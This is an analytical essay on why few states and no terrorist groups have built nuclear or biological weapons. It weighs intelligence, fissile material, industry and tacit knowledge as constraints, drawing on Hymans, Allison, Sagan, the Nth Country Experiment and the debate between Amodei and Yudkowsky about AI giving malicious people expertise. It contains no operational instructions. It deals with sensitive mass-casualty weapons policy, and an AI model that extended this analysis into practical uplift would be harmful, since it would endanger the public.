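# What limits the development of nuclear and biological weapons, and how much intelligence matters

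## What such weapons require and who has built them

A nuclear weapon releases energy held in atomic nuclei. A biological weapon spreads a disease-causing organism, or a poison that an organism makes. Both are mass-casualty weapons, meaning they can kill thousands of people or more in one use.

Scientists announced in 1939 that a nuclear fission chain reaction was possible. According to Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear*, the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union, Germany and Japan each began a small exploratory programme. American officials expanded theirs into a full industrial effort, the Manhattan Project, which produced the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid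 heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm peace research institute's yearbook, lists these nine and puts the world total at about 12,187 warheads. No terrorist group or other organisation outside a government is known to have had a nuclear weapon.

Few states have built nuclear weapons, even though the knowledge required is old. Biological weapons are similarly puzzling, since more states have probably worked on them than have built a nuclear bomb, yet armies have hardly used them. People who study these weapons disagree about what has been in short supply, partly because they use terms loosely.

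### Inputs and constraints

The definition of a mass-casualty weapon excludes weapons such as the "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A dirty bomb could do great economic damage, but according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the risk to lives is dramatically lower than with a nuclear weapon. Biological weapons fit the definition less neatly than nuclear ones because, although some could in principle kill on that scale, most actual uses have killed far fewer people. This history therefore includes biological programmes based on what their sponsors hoped to get.

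Cognitive capacity is the ability of a person, a group or a machine to solve problems by thinking. These three kinds of capacity differ in practice. People who say that the first atomic bomb took geniuses mean individual talent. A group's accumulated knowledge is what its members jointly know, much of it inherited. A physics student today can therefore follow arguments that were at the edge of research in 1939 without being cleverer than the physicists of that year. Machine ability is what a computer system can do with the same kinds of problem, and it differs from talent because people can copy a program at will, unlike a gifted physicist.

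A necessary input is anything a project cannot do without. A binding constraint is the necessary input whose shortage currently holds the project back, so that more of the other inputs helps little. A bakery, for example, needs flour, water, a baker and an oven. If the oven is full all morning, it is the binding constraint, and a second baker or more flour will barely increase output. Once the owner buys another oven, the baker may become the binding constraint. Water is as necessary as the oven, but it is never the binding constraint because the tap supplies plenty.

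Building a bomb takes clever people, but cleverer people, or more of them, would not necessarily build one sooner. That depends on what each builder lacks. Soviet spies gave Moscow a reasonably complete picture of what the Manhattan Project had done and what had worked. Soviet administrators distrusted the stolen data and made their own scientists replicate it, but Wellerstein writes that the main limit on the first Soviet bomb was the supply of raw materials.

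The bakery example is simpler than a real project, which is often short of several things at once. It also leaves out the possibility that a resourceful baker could fit more loaves into the same oven. Economists call it substitution when more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. How far thinking can substitute for the other inputs is one of the main points in dispute.

### The nuclear count

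How many states have tried to build nuclear weapons depends on what counts as trying. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that some thirty-one countries at least explored the possibility of a programme, seventeen launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Another posting of the paper's summary gives sixteen launches but the same other figures. The ten that acquired weapons are the nine states that have them today and South Africa, which built a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it in the early 1990s. That group excludes Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed and agreed to give them up to Russia.

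In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Hymans counts only projects that followed a state's decision to pursue the bomb, leaving out states that were keeping the option open. He also arrives at seventeen. Seven began between the 1940s and the 1960s, and all of them succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, only those of Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea succeeded, and they took about seventeen years on average. The projects in Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria ended without a weapon, Libya's after thirty-three years. Hymans left Iran's case open. Iran is still not among SIPRI's nine nuclear-armed states, and the timeline in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The History of Nuclear Proliferation* now runs up to the recent American and Israeli strikes on its nuclear sites.

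*The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), an article with an updated version of the same chart, reports a "rough consensus" among scholars on seventeen, but Hymans himself calls all lists of past proliferators quite unreliable. He began with a widely used data set by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, removed Argentina because his own research had convinced him that it never had a weapons project, and added Yugoslavia because of an order President Tito gave in 1974. The list includes India's project of 1964 to 1974, although its stated aim was a "peaceful nuclear explosive". His chart dates North Korea's success to 2009 because he judges its 2006 test a failure, while Wellerstein gives 2006. *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, a critical review of the political science, also warns that the data may be inaccurate or incomplete.

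None of those choices would undo the fall from seven successes in seven projects before 1970 to three in ten afterwards. The line between exploring and pursuing a weapon might matter more. Germany and Japan had small wartime programmes, and Wellerstein names Australia, Switzerland and Taiwan among the states that did weapons research during the Cold War but never acquired weapons. None of the five is among Hymans's seventeen. Efforts that stalled before leaders committed to them are not counted as failures, which may partly explain the perfect record before 1970. Hymans notes that other lists of dedicated projects show the same trend. That supports the individual codings, but it is less reassuring about the exclusion of uncommitted efforts, since those lists are filtered too. This exclusion less easily explains why successful projects have taken longer, which Hymans blames on management.

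By Bleek's count, about 160 of the world's more than 190 states have never explored a nuclear weapons programme. *States' motivations to acquire or forgo nuclear weapons* points out that most states that did run a programme eventually gave up the ambition, and that forecasts of nuclear spread have been too high ever since 1945. A count of programmes doesn't show whether a state without the bomb is unable to build it or doesn't want it.

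The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids member states that already had nuclear weapons to help spread them and forbids all other members to build them. It also recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology under international inspection. Nearly every state has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal. In May 2026, the treaty's review conference closed without a final document for the third time in a row.

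### The biological count

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, bans all development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no verification system, and attempts to add one have failed.

That missing system is one reason nobody has a firm count of biological programmes. The Soviet Union ran a heavily funded offensive programme even though it was one of the convention's three depositary states, the governments that hold its official documents. According to the Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), outsiders knew very little about the programme until the first Soviet weapons biologist defected to Britain in 1989. If a programme of that size could stay hidden for so long, smaller ones may have started and ended unnoticed.

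At least twelve countries have had biological weapons programmes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A count that includes probable and possible cases comes to twenty-three. The number running at once has ranged from none in 1920 to perhaps eight in 1990. Most programmes were small and unsophisticated, but a few were large. Japan's Unit 731, which the Center dates from 1932 to 1945, was an enormous programme that carried out plague attacks on Chinese cities. The United States also had a large offensive programme, which it ended in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed.

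The evidence for present-day biological weapons programmes is mostly accusation. The US State Department (2025) devoted entries in its yearly compliance report to China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the department repeated its concern about what China had failed to disclose and added that the Chinese military was continuing research with possible weapons uses. A legislative text of the US Congress quotes the department's stronger 2021 finding that Russia "maintains an offensive BW [biological weapons] program". In the same year the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), at the US National Defense University, said that there was no public reporting of any country maintaining a large offensive programme. Outside readers have no good way to check either statement, but the two are compatible, since a programme can exist without being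 large and governments can hold intelligence that they do not publish.

Use of biological weapons is rarer than possession. The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction lists covert German operations in the First World War, substantial Japanese attacks on China and some clandestine use against Germany in Europe in the Second World War, and very limited known use since 1945. It also finds relatively little evidence that terrorists have been interested in biological agents. W. Seth Carus of the National Defense University reviewed the literature on actual and alleged attacks. He found, as summarised in *What do we really know about the history of biological weapons use?* (2015), that illicit use has been more common than many people realise, but that its effects were relatively limited and many of the attacks described in the literature never happened. Writers on terrorism most often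 discuss Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that tried to produce biological agents in the 1990s but killed people with a chemical agent.

Only a handful of groups have tried to build such weapons, so their record is weak evidence of how hard the task is. The absence of a success may reflect low interest as much as difficulty. If many groups had tried hard and failed, one could conclude that the task is beyond groups of that kind.

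### Five explanations and three questions

Writers have offered five explanations for this history. The first is a shortage of intelligence, since solving the problems is the hard part and few people can do it. The second is a shortage of materials, especially fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. The third is a lack of industry, since such weapons require plant, power and suppliers that only a substantial economy has. The fourth is that projects fail because of poor management and a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain from practice and contact with skilled people and that written instructions do not fully convey. The fifth is chance, since nature fixes which weapons are possible and how hard they are to make, and people find out only by accident.

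Defenders of these explanations are often answering different questions, so the explanations conflict less than they seem to. The questions are whether anybody ever invents a given weapon, whether a particular state builds it once the world knows that it works, and whether a small group could build it without a state's help. Chance has a great deal to do with invention, but it does little to explain why Libya failed in thirty-three years to build a weapon that others had tested long before. Difficulty getting materials may slow a state down and stop a small group altogether. Experts roughly agree on this for nuclear weapons. Wellerstein reports the general conclusion that even a well-organised and well-financed terrorist group would depend on fissile material that some state had already made.

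Much of the argument about nuclear terrorism extrapolates from states to stateless groups, and people have reached opposite conclusions this way. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Hymans quotes, predicted in 1976 that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries with government support would not find it difficult to make nuclear bombs. In 1982 he thought that an organisation other than a national government might have a few by the end of the decade, or failing that in the 1990s. No such organisation is known to have got one. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* points to the poor results of recent state projects and argues that if so many states still find the bomb this hard to make, claims that stateless groups could easily make one deserve great scepticism.

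Graham Allison, a political scientist who takes nuclear terrorism much more seriously, counters that most terrorist groups have an easier task than states because they want a single device and no production line. He is right that the two aims differ, so a state's failure to build an arsenal is weaker evidence about small groups than it first appears. But Hymans measures success by a first explosion, or in rare cases a first operational weapon without a test, and six of the ten projects in his chart that began since 1970 ended without reaching even that stage.

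## Intelligence as the main constraint

People who see intelligence as the main constraint know that a bomb also needs uranium and factories. But they argue that somebody had to work out what uranium was good for and how to run the factories, so a shortage of either is really a shortage of people who can solve the problem. They make three arguments, each using "intelligence" in a different sense. The first is about the general ability of a species, and compares humans with other animals. The second is about the talent of the few physicists who got the first atomic bomb projects going. The third is about people who would like to kill thousands but lack the expertise of a trained biologist. Evidence about one of these kinds of intelligence is often poor evidence about the others.

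### Why only humans have such weapons

In *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, imagines the animals of five million years ago. Predators had teeth and claws, prey had shells and venom, and no species had a weapon that beat all the rest. The ancestors of humans had soft fingers and no metal, and their bodies could not produce enough heat to melt any. Nobody who saw a film of a nuclear explosion and was told that an animal from Earth had caused it would have guessed the ancestors of humans.

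Yudkowsky complains that people say intelligence is no match for a gun "as if guns had grown on trees". Humans invented guns, and they also invented money, which works only because people keep believing in it. Similarly, uranium ore lay in the ground throughout human history, but it became an ingredient of a weapon only once physicists understood the atomic nucleus. On this view, when a bomb project fails for lack of enriched uranium, it fails on a problem that other people have solved by thinking.

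Yudkowsky also takes intelligence to be one general ability, which let people cure smallpox and build aeroplanes as well as bombs. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise lists the atomic bomb and biological weapons alongside penicillin and the transistor radio as technical advances. The comparison still matters in arguments about AI. For example, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares opened their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a chapter called "Humanity's Special Power".

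Yudkowsky's argument explains well why humans have nuclear weapons and wolves do not. It explains much less of the human record, because a difference between humans and wolves can't account for why Pakistan built a bomb and Libya failed to. People once overcame a shortage by thinking, but it doesn't follow that the next project needs more thinking. A baker whose oven is full needs a second oven, even though the first ovens had to be invented. Yudkowsky could answer that people differ little from one another compared with the gap between people and wolves, so human history can't show what a much larger difference would do. That is a fair reply, but it also means that human history gives him little support.

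Researchers also disagree about whether individual intelligence gave humans their lead. Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich, who study how culture evolves, argued in *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016) that technology comes mostly from groups. People copy what others do, sometimes improve it by luck or small adjustments, and combine it with ideas from elsewhere. Nobody needs to understand everything the group can do. A large, well-connected population produces more of these improvements and loses fewer of them when somebody dies.

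The timing fits their account better than Yudkowsky's. Vinding (2020) points out in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the great leap in human abilities did not come soon after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees diverged. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old and has farmed for only about the last 12,000. We would expect such a long delay if knowledge had to accumulate first, but not if large brains were enough.

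Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues also tested the effect of group size in an experiment published in 2014. Over ten rounds, participants learned an image-editing task from people who had done it before them. Skill increased over the rounds when each learner could study the work of five predecessors, and it ended well above the level in chains where each learner had only one. But learning to edit images is very different from developing metallurgy over generations. Archaeologists also disagree about the best-known historical case, the apparent loss of complex tools in Tasmania after rising seas cut the island off. The evidence that group size matters is decent, but nobody has measured how much of human technology it explains.

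Brains matter as well as culture, since no number of chimpanzees, however well connected, would build a reactor. Yudkowsky can also keep a version of his argument by counting what a group jointly knows as "intelligence", but he can then no longer draw the inference he most wants. If humans have nuclear weapons because millions of people accumulated knowledge over thousands of years, the comparison with other animals gives little reason to think that one very clever mind, starting without that knowledge, would obtain them. The idea of a collective brain weakens this argument more than it weakens the other two.

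### The refugee physicists

The argument from rare talent begins in 1939, when a few physicists had thought a great deal about an atomic bomb but almost no government had. Many of these physicists had fled Hitler or his allies. One of them, the Hungarian Leo Szilard, had imagined a nuclear chain reaction years before anyone discovered fission. With help from two other Hungarians, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, he drafted a letter of warning to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed that August. A chapter in *The Invisible Future* quotes the letter's call for "watchfulness, and if necessary quick action" by the government.

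Events in Britain make a better case that talent mattered. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Austria and Germany, were working in Birmingham but were barred from secret radar research because they were foreign. Most physicists who had considered a bomb supposed that it would need an impractically large amount of uranium. In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Peierls worked out that a bomb made with uranium-235 would need far less, and they sent the British government a short memorandum explaining this. A British committee reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, which helped persuade American officials to begin a full industrial effort.

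During those months, thinking was the binding constraint. Frisch and Peierls reached their conclusion without a factory or enriched uranium, and neither would have helped a government that believed a bomb was impossible. If they had not done the calculation, somebody else probably would have, but perhaps a year or two later. During a world war, that delay could have determined whether a bomb existed before the fighting ended.

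The episode is weaker evidence that only a few people could see what was coming. Physicists in all five of the countries that began exploratory programmes had read about fission and drawn the obvious conclusion. Szilard understood the danger, and his main difficulty in America was getting a hearing. For that he needed Einstein's fame and the help of Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt. The letter asked for money for experiments and for attention to the uranium ore supply. The committee Roosevelt appointed in response had only a few thousand dollars to spend at first.

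Muthukrishna and Henrich's work weakens this argument too, though less than it weakens the comparison between species. The refugees had trained in a small circle of European laboratories whose members read one another's papers and visited one another constantly. News of fission went from Berlin to Copenhagen and on to the United States within weeks. Part of what looks like individual brilliance came from being well placed in a well-connected group. But many other physicists belonged to the same group and did not do what Frisch and Peierls did.

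The argument also applies mainly to the first bomb. After August 1945 everyone knew that such a weapon worked, so later governments didn't need exceptional physicists to establish that. If a shortage of such physicists had still been holding projects back, one would expect projects to get easier as the physics moved into textbooks, but Hymans's record of projects shows that they got harder.

### Ability and motive

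The third argument leaves governments aside. Its modern origin is a magazine article by Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Some people compared the article to Einstein's letter, according to Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology*. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) contrasted twentieth-century weapons with what he expected from genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical programmes had tended to be large. He expected the new technologies to need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them", he wrote, and he coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He feared these technologies more because their products could copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once.

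Joy therefore agreed that materials held back nuclear weapons. He claimed that knowledge would become the main constraint on other weapons once they no longer required rare materials or large facilities. He thought the world was "on the cusp" of giving individuals and small groups the power to cause mass destruction. None has caused destruction on that scale in the twenty-six years since, which counts against his timing.

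Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, read Joy's article when it came out and built on it in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Fortune (2026) reported that the essay appeared on 26 January 2026 and that Amodei had been warning about AI and biological weapons for years. Amodei rejects Joy's proposal to give up whole areas of technology, but thinks Joy saw the problem early.

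Amodei argues that mass killing takes both ability and motive. A person able to cause an epidemic today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a steady temperament, and so has a lot to lose and seldom wants to kill strangers. The people who do want to are more often disturbed loners who lack the discipline or training. Amodei suspects that ability and motive are negatively correlated, and he fears that AI will break that correlation by guiding a malicious person with ordinary skills through work that now takes an expert.

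Amodei answers the objection that many terrorists are fairly well educated by saying that this is to be expected if attacks are hard, because only able people succeed at them. Suppose a country of 100 million people has one million with the skill for a biological attack. One in a million of the skilled people wants to carry one out, compared with ten in a million of everyone else. One person then has both the skill and the wish, and 990 have only the wish. Every successful attacker would be highly skilled, even though skilled people are ten times less likely to want to attack. If some form of help gave everyone the skill, the number with both would rise from 1 to 991.

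On the same numbers, Amodei's argument seems to depend less on the negative correlation than he implies. If the wish were equally common among skilled and unskilled people, about ten of the 991 would already have the skill, and giving it to everyone would still raise the number of people with both about a hundredfold. Most of the increase comes from skill being rare. This helps his argument, because he gives examples of the correlation but doesn't measure it. His answer about educated terrorists is less convincing for groups whose attacks took little skill, because success in those attacks would do little to select for educated people.

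Amodei says he has rarely seen the best objection, which is that people who could use such help may not want it. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at a chosen victim, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. It might also take months of patient work. He adds that the methods of mass murderers follow fashion. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, mass shootings spread later, and no new technology explains the change. This suggests that most people who want to kill don't look for the deadliest method available, so my invented 991 would be smaller.

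He nevertheless calls this "very flimsy protection", because fashions change and some terrorists are patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't come as soon as it became widely possible, but that the risk is serious across millions of people and several years. That seems right, since a small probability for each person can add up to a large one. But the size of the danger depends almost entirely on the probability for each person, which nobody knows.

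Amodei also disagrees with Joy about what unskilled people lack. Joy thought they needed only knowledge. Amodei says published information was never enough because it leaves out much of the practical know-how, and here he concedes a good deal to people who stress tacit knowledge. He compares the help he fears from AI to a patient technician talking someone through a computer fault over weeks. Researchers have begun to test whether a machine can give that kind of help. Amodei says much of the argument also applies to nuclear technology, but the passage he quotes from Joy gives a reason to doubt this, since a loner with perfect instructions would still have no fissile material.

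The idea of the collective brain is mostly compatible with this argument. A virologist learns most of her skill from teachers and colleagues, and a loner is handicapped because he has no such people to learn from. A machine that passed on what the group knows would remove part of that handicap, whatever his natural ability. "Expertise" would therefore be a better word than "intelligence" for what Amodei describes AI giving to malicious people.

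### The anthrax letters of 2001

Amodei accepts that some people have both the ability and the motive, but says they are rare. One of his examples is Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who killed three people in seventeen years and avoided capture for nearly twenty. Joy said it was lucky that Kaczynski was not a molecular biologist. Kaczynski plainly had high general intelligence, so his case fits the idea that specialised training matters more than intelligence, although he may never have wanted to kill thousands.

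Another attacker Amodei cites did have the training, if the US government identified him correctly. In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist whom the government later cleared and compensated. The FBI then concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax for decades at the US Army's biodefence institute, had sent the letters alone.

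Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so the case never went to trial. Some of his colleagues doubted his guilt. A committee of the National Academies reviewed the FBI's laboratory work and reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The Justice Department also relied on other evidence, most of it circumstantial, and stood by its conclusion. Amodei writes that Ivins "seems to have" organised the attacks, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

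If Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the case partly supports Amodei, because a skilled insider did what no untrained loner is known to have done. But Ivins also had a laboratory, authorised access to dangerous material and colleagues who trusted him, and we can't tell from the case whether his skill or one of these advantages mattered most. Prosecutors suggested that he wanted to revive support for the anthrax vaccine he worked on, and some of the letters included an instruction to take penicillin, which does not look like an attempt to kill as many people as possible. Amodei says that none of his examples involved a contagious agent because even these people could not make or obtain one. In Ivins's case, a lack of desire to use one is at least as good an explanation.

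### The "law of mad science"

Joy and Amodei both describe a barrier that gets lower over time. In a chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. The name refers to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky was writing about computing power, which he thought would make it easier to build an AI but no easier to build a safe one. Others have since applied the line to weapons and technology in general.

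The serious claim behind the joke is that a task requires less intelligence as knowledge accumulates. This is clearly true of many tasks. Once someone has solved a problem, others can look up the answer, and tools then do some of the work that used to require understanding.

Even a slow, steady fall in the required IQ would greatly increase the number of people who meet it, because IQ scores roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 100, and few people score far above the average. Suppose that some act of destruction needed an IQ of 160, which about one person in 32,000 has. At Yudkowsky's rate, the requirement would drop to 145 after twenty-two and a half years, and about one person in 740 would meet it. After the same time again it would be 130, which about one person in 44 would meet. The number of able people would grow more than seven hundredfold in forty-five years, which is why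 the law fits so well with the argument about ability and motive.

But Yudkowsky offered no data for his rate, and his law is best read as a quip. Even a sympathetic writer calls it "vague and imprecise" in the forum post *open problems in the law of mad science*. The writer asks whether the size and timing of each drop are constant, and what drives them. He or she guesses that economic growth is the main cause, and wonders whether population size matters and when the decline began.

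When the security expert Bruce Schneier (2015) posted the line on his blog, readers raised more basic objections. One said he could probably find enough information to build a nuclear bomb but would never get the materials. Another pointed out that people can hire specialists or buy finished components, so money and contacts may matter more than the IQ of whoever is in charge. A third thought defenders also gain from new technology. These are only blog comments, but the first agrees with what Wellerstein reports about terrorists and fissile material.

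To test the quip, a researcher would have to replace "destroy the world" with a defined outcome that can be observed. She would have to hold materials, money, time and the number of helpers fixed, because otherwise the effect of cheaper equipment could be mistaken for a fall in the intelligence required. She would also need people of known ability to attempt comparable, presumably harmless tasks with the tools available at different dates. Nobody appears to have done this over any long period.

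IQ would still be an awkward measure. Test-makers reset the average to 100 as populations get better at the tests. One of Schneier's readers noted that raw performance has risen by about three IQ points a decade, or roughly half a point every eighteen months, although the rise has stalled or reversed in some countries. A task that never became easier would therefore seem to need about half a point less IQ every eighteen months, enough to account for nearly half of the decline in Yudkowsky's law.

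## Materials as the main constraint

People who think materials are the main constraint usually care more about preventing nuclear weapons than about explaining their history. In *Preventable Nightmare*, a 2004 newspaper article, Allison argued that physics makes the matter simple: "no highly enriched uranium or plutonium, no nuclear explosion". He wanted governments to guard all weapons and weapons-usable material as securely as the gold at Fort Knox, to allow no new national plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and to accept no new nuclear-armed states. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts, wants to go further by shrinking existing stocks and ending the production and use of both materials.

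This view is attractive because it reduces the problem to securing a limited amount of fissile material. A government can't find everyone who might want a bomb or suppress physics that students have been learning for eighty years, but it can guard the material. Allison therefore called nuclear terrorism "a finite challenge".

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, but the claim that whoever controls the material controls the weapon is much stronger. Material is the main constraint only if a project could get everything else fairly easily, including the knowledge to design a bomb. An American laboratory tested part of that assumption in the 1960s.

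### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth nuclear-armed state in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", meaning whichever came next. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to find out how far such a country could get without secret information. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original two later left.

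The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtains and publishes government records, has released documents on how the experiment worked. The physicists could use only published literature and unclassified technical help, including computing. They and the committee overseeing them communicated only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give away a secret. By 1967 the physicists had a design on paper, and the experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. A State Department notice said that three young physicists working part-time had achieved a workable design in about three years.

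Many people have taken this to show that knowledge was no longer the binding constraint. The Manhattan Project had gathered some of the best physicists in the world, but they did not know at first whether a bomb was possible. The Livermore physicists were beginners by comparison, but they knew that it was, and they had two decades of publications to read. If three such people were enough, almost any government that wanted a bomb could find designers, so something else must have held it back. The experiment's cost estimate also supported this conclusion, since the largest expense was producing fissile material.

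Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, doubted that the design was any good. Government censors had removed the parts of the report that would settle the question, and the uncensored parts of the laboratory's own review suggested that the physicists were overconfident. The best evidence of success was one participant's memory, decades later, of a favourable remark by a senior colleague, James Frank. Wellerstein concluded that people should not cite the experiment as proof that designing a nuclear weapon is easy. Documents released since then show that Frank also told officials at the time that the experiment had succeeded. That is better evidence than a late recollection, but Frank worked for the laboratory that ran the experiment, and the technical basis for his verdict is still secret.

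Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore selected its recruits strictly, and he put these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. That is still a large group, and a state would need only a few people of that ability.

The more serious limitation is that nobody built anything. The physicists were allowed to assume that their imaginary country had laboratories, factories and fissile material. Wellerstein regards a paper design as trivial compared with producing the material and making a working device. The experiment also tested only knowledge of weapon design, and a state could have plenty of that without knowing how to run the plants that supply the material. Someone who thinks intelligence is the main constraint can therefore accept the result and say that production requires the hard thinking.

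### Material as a product

Uranium is mined, but weapons-usable uranium and plutonium have to be made in large, expensive plants. Saying that a state's project failed for lack of fissile material therefore explains little, because the shortage usually results from weak industry, poor organisation or a lack of outside help.

The explanation works much better for a terrorist group, which would have to rely on a state's material and could not build a bomb without it. Allison was writing mainly about terrorists, and his slogan is more convincing about them than about governments.

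Controlling the material may still be governments' best option, even if its scarcity has deeper causes. They can't easily stop other countries from industrialising, but they can lock up or remove a stock of uranium. Allison's *Nuclear Terrorism: Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?* (2018) describes their progress. The number of states with weapons-usable material fell from fifty-two in 1991 to thirty-eight in 2009 and twenty-four in 2016. Ukraine had given up all of its material by 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea. Since 2004, operators had closed more than fifty civilian research reactors or converted them to fuel unsuitable for weapons. An amended treaty that took effect in 2016 required its members to protect nuclear material within their own borders as well as in international transport.

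It is harder to say how much safer this made people. In 2004 Allison thought that terrorists would more likely than not explode a nuclear bomb somewhere within ten years unless governments did much more to prevent it. He bet colleagues $51 to their $49 that it would happen, and lost. In 2018 he again put the odds at 51 per cent or higher, this time for the decade ending in 2024, and again no attack came. He had argued after the first decade, correctly, that we can learn very little from a single outcome when the odds are nearly even.

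Two decades give us a bit more evidence than one. If the chance of an attack had been 51 per cent in each decade, there would be about a 24 per cent chance of two decades without one. If it had been 5 per cent, that chance would be about 90 per cent, so the record is nearly four times as likely under the lower figure. This comparison is too harsh on Allison's first forecast, because governments did take many of the measures he wanted. But his second forecast already took those measures into account, and the attack-free decade it covered is by itself about twice as likely under the lower figure.

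A low risk could mean that controls on material worked, but it could also mean that few groups could or would have used the material if they had got it. Allison says poor organisation seems to have been the terrorists' "Achilles' heel". If he is right, better guards prevented fewer attacks than the fall from fifty-two states to twenty-four suggests.

### Counting the states that could build a bomb

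Researchers call a state's technical ability to build nuclear weapons nuclear latency. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, said that by some estimates forty or more countries had the know-how to build them. He added that they would also need the fissile material. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) shows how often people left out the need for material when repeating his claim. Greenpeace, for example, said ElBaradei had admitted that thirty-five to forty countries could build atomic weapons in several months.

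Sagan, a political scientist, thinks many of his colleagues made a similar mistake. One widely used method estimated a country's latency from its general industry, using the assembly of cars, radios and televisions as a stand-in for certain specialists. An updated version counted forty-eight capable states in 1992, on the assumption that all of them could buy uranium. A later data set, by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, gave Trinidad and Tobago a higher latency in 2001 than North Korea, which tested a nuclear device five years later. It also rated South Africa as less than fully capable, although the country had already built six bombs and still owned highly enriched uranium.

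These errors matter for policy. In an earlier book, Hymans argued from the long lists of capable states that controls on nuclear supplies were becoming less useful, and that tightening them might only antagonise governments that did not want a bomb. Sagan replies that the lists were wrong. Counting only states that can make fissile material leaves far fewer that could build a weapon quickly, which strengthens the case for controlling supplies. But Sagan's correction does not address Hymans's worry about antagonising governments, which does not depend on the lists.

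Sagan is just as critical of technical studies that concentrated on fissile material and neglected politics. In 1977 a team led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter sorted states without nuclear weapons by their access to material and estimated how long each group would need to build a bomb. Because the team based its estimates on American experience, it assumed that every government would be as competent, united and hurried as the United States had been.

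The team's list also shows how poorly access to material predicts who will build a bomb. It put nine states closest to one: Japan, West Germany, South Africa, Belgium, Taiwan, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada and Sweden. Only South Africa went on to acquire nuclear weapons. So did Pakistan, which Wohlstetter's team thought had no usable material at the time. Today, having a uranium enrichment plant is also a poor guide to whether a country has nuclear weapons. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Fissile material stocks*, fourteen countries run such plants, and six of them have no nuclear weapons: Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Argentina, Brazil and Iran.

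Politics can slow a nuclear project as well as decide whether it starts. Sagan gives the example of Egypt in the 1960s, where President Nasser kept the nuclear programme short of money partly because its head was an ally of his main rival. Sagan concludes that no single measure of latency will work, because two states with identical equipment may take very different lengths of time to build a bomb. Every state would still need fissile material, but an inventory of that material is a poor way to forecast who will have the bomb.

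### Stocks and controls in 2026

The world has plenty of fissile material. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. Nearly nine-tenths of the uranium was in weapons or available for them. About three-quarters of the plutonium was not, mostly because it came from civilian programmes or because its owners had promised not to use it in weapons. Russia and the United States held about 90 per cent of the plutonium that was available for weapons. Fissile material is therefore scarce only for those who do not already hold it, and the materials argument depends on governments keeping it from them.

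They are putting less effort into this than in the 1990s, when Russia and the United States promised to take part of their military stocks permanently out of use. Russia suspended its participation in the main plutonium agreement in 2016 and formally left in October 2025. The United States cancelled its own plan to dilute and bury surplus plutonium in May 2025. India and Pakistan are still producing material for military use, and the panel believes Israel is too.

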